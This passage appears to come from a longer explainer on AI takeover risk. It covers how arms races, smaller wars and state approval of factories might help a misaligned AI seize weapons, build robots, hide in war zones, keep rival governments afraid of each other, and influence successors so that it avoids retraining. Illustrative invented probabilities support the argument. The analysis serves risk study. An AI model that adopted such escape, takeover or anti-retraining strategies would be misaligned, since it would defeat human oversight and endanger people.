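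Cotra proposes that companies sell access to any model they use internally, and that they train models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would have to check both. Keeping several companies evenly matched would spread power more widely, but she notes that a closer race would leave less time for safety work. One reader, Linch, thought governments were more likely to nationalise the companies, partly or fully. A single government might then control the best model, the arsenal and the arms orders, and a misaligned model could benefit from all three.

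### Smaller wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look beyond the United States and China to civil wars, proxy wars and wars between lesser powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They suggest that such wars could lead people to deploy misaligned AI hastily and give it riskier permissions, and could make it harder to detect or stop. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not put probabilities on it.

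The permissions hypothesis concerns what an AI is allowed to see and do. Access to military data and internal messages would help a misaligned system understand its situation. The power to issue commands would let it act on what it learned, and freedom from human approval would let it continue longer before anyone noticed. Kempkey and colleagues think the danger is greatest in fragile states after years of war. A government that has lost many of its officials and officers might replace them with AI, leaving few people able to supervise the AI.

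This would be capture by handover, but it would rarely give an AI a decisive share of the world's forces, because a fragile state may have only a few working aircraft. AI might instead strengthen a weak state by improving its records, reducing corruption and helping the remaining officials keep control.

A war zone might be more useful as a hiding place. Kempkey and colleagues describe three obstacles to stopping a rogue AI there. Outsiders may lack reliable information, they may be unable to tell whether an AI caused a particular event, and perhaps nobody has the authority or safe access to shut the system down. These conditions would suit a small drone workshop, or perhaps the kind of headquarters Karnofsky imagines, but not a robot industry, which needs steady electricity and thousands of suppliers. The Islamic State cast mortar rounds in Mosul but lost its foundries when the front line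 moved.

Smaller wars could also speed up the race between the great powers, which copy the weapons they see working. All these effects depend on lesser powers obtaining highly capable AI, perhaps through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast when this might happen.

### The invented model with permission to build

In the earlier model, a secret 36-month build-up faced a 3 per cent monthly chance of being stopped and failed 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for a seizure. Now suppose that a government approves the factories because it fears a rival, and that this cuts the monthly chance of being stopped to 0.5 per cent. The chance of failure over 36 months becomes

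1 − 0.995³⁶ ≈ 17 per cent

A seizure would be safer for the AI only if automation brought its failure rate below 17 per cent. At the old failure rate of 40 per cent, an approved build-up could last eight and a half years before seizure became the better choice. The limit for a secret build-up was 17 months.

Approval has such a large effect because, in the model, a finished build-up counts as victory and discovery is the only danger. The next table adds other invented risks to the approved project, one at a time.

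| Added assumption | Chance that a 36-month build-up fails |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The finished robots must defeat the remaining human forces, and fail 20% of the time | 33% |
| The race ends after two years, and the monthly risk returns to 3% | 38% |
| A rival state has a 1% chance each month of destroying the project | 42% |
| Developers have a 5% chance each month of retraining or replacing the AI | 87% |

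Retraining and replacement make the largest difference. Even if government permission protects the factory, the company can still retrain or replace the model that designed the robots, and competition might make companies replace their models more often. That model would need to influence its successors, as Agent-4 does, or depend on a slow military approval process to keep it in service.

The row for the end of the race suggests that an AI relying on approved factories would have a reason to keep the two governments afraid of each other until the robots were ready, because it loses its protection if they make peace before then. The original model did not include this motive.

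The first added risk is that authorised building still ends with something very like a seizure. Until the AI acts, its robots work for their owners and may stand beside human soldiers. However, the AI has had years to make the seizure easier by designing the robots itself.

A race could also make capturing existing weapons less likely to fail, but more slowly. A government can approve a factory long before its army has replaced enough crews with AI for a seizure to succeed five times in six. Rivalry alone would therefore favour authorised building first and capture later. An early war could change that order, because armies might hand control to AI before any robot factory had opened.

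### What rivals do to protect themselves

A rival state has satellites, spies and a strong motive to look for new factories. It is also less likely than the local government to believe they are harmless. If it might bomb or sabotage a build-up, the local government's approval helps much less, as the 42 per cent in the table illustrates.

But a rival may also respond by building more weapons or industry of its own. Scharre thinks China's nuclear expansion, including its new silo fields, is partly a reaction to American advances in drones, satellites and other systems. If one country's robot industry led its rival to approve one too, a misaligned AI, or a pair of them, would end up with more factories. Being watched would hurt an AI mainly if the rival preferred an attack or a treaty to a matching programme.

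States also protect their command systems because their enemies are trying to break in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI could improve these defences, but could also undermine them and threaten command and control. A state that isolated its networks and checked every order would make it harder for an outside AI to seize its weapons, but these measures would be much less effective against an AI that the state had put in command.

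Rivalry also keeps armies separate. China will not let an American company run its missiles, so no single system is likely to command both forces. Suppose the AIs need both countries' weapons, and each attempt to seize one country's weapons has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, both succeed only 36 per cent of the time. If the two systems share a fault and act together, the figure could be as high as 60 per cent. Theft could weaken the separation, and in *AI 2027* China steals one of OpenBrain's models. Alliances could also weaken it, since friendly armies often buy from the same suppliers and connect their networks to fight together.

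Under President Biden, the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Nobody can check such a promise the way analysts count silos, because the evidence lies in software and procedures that no nuclear state will show to another. Scharre would like Russia to join them, but he argues that the United States should keep the rule whatever other countries do, since automating a nuclear launch would be unwise even if a rival had done it.
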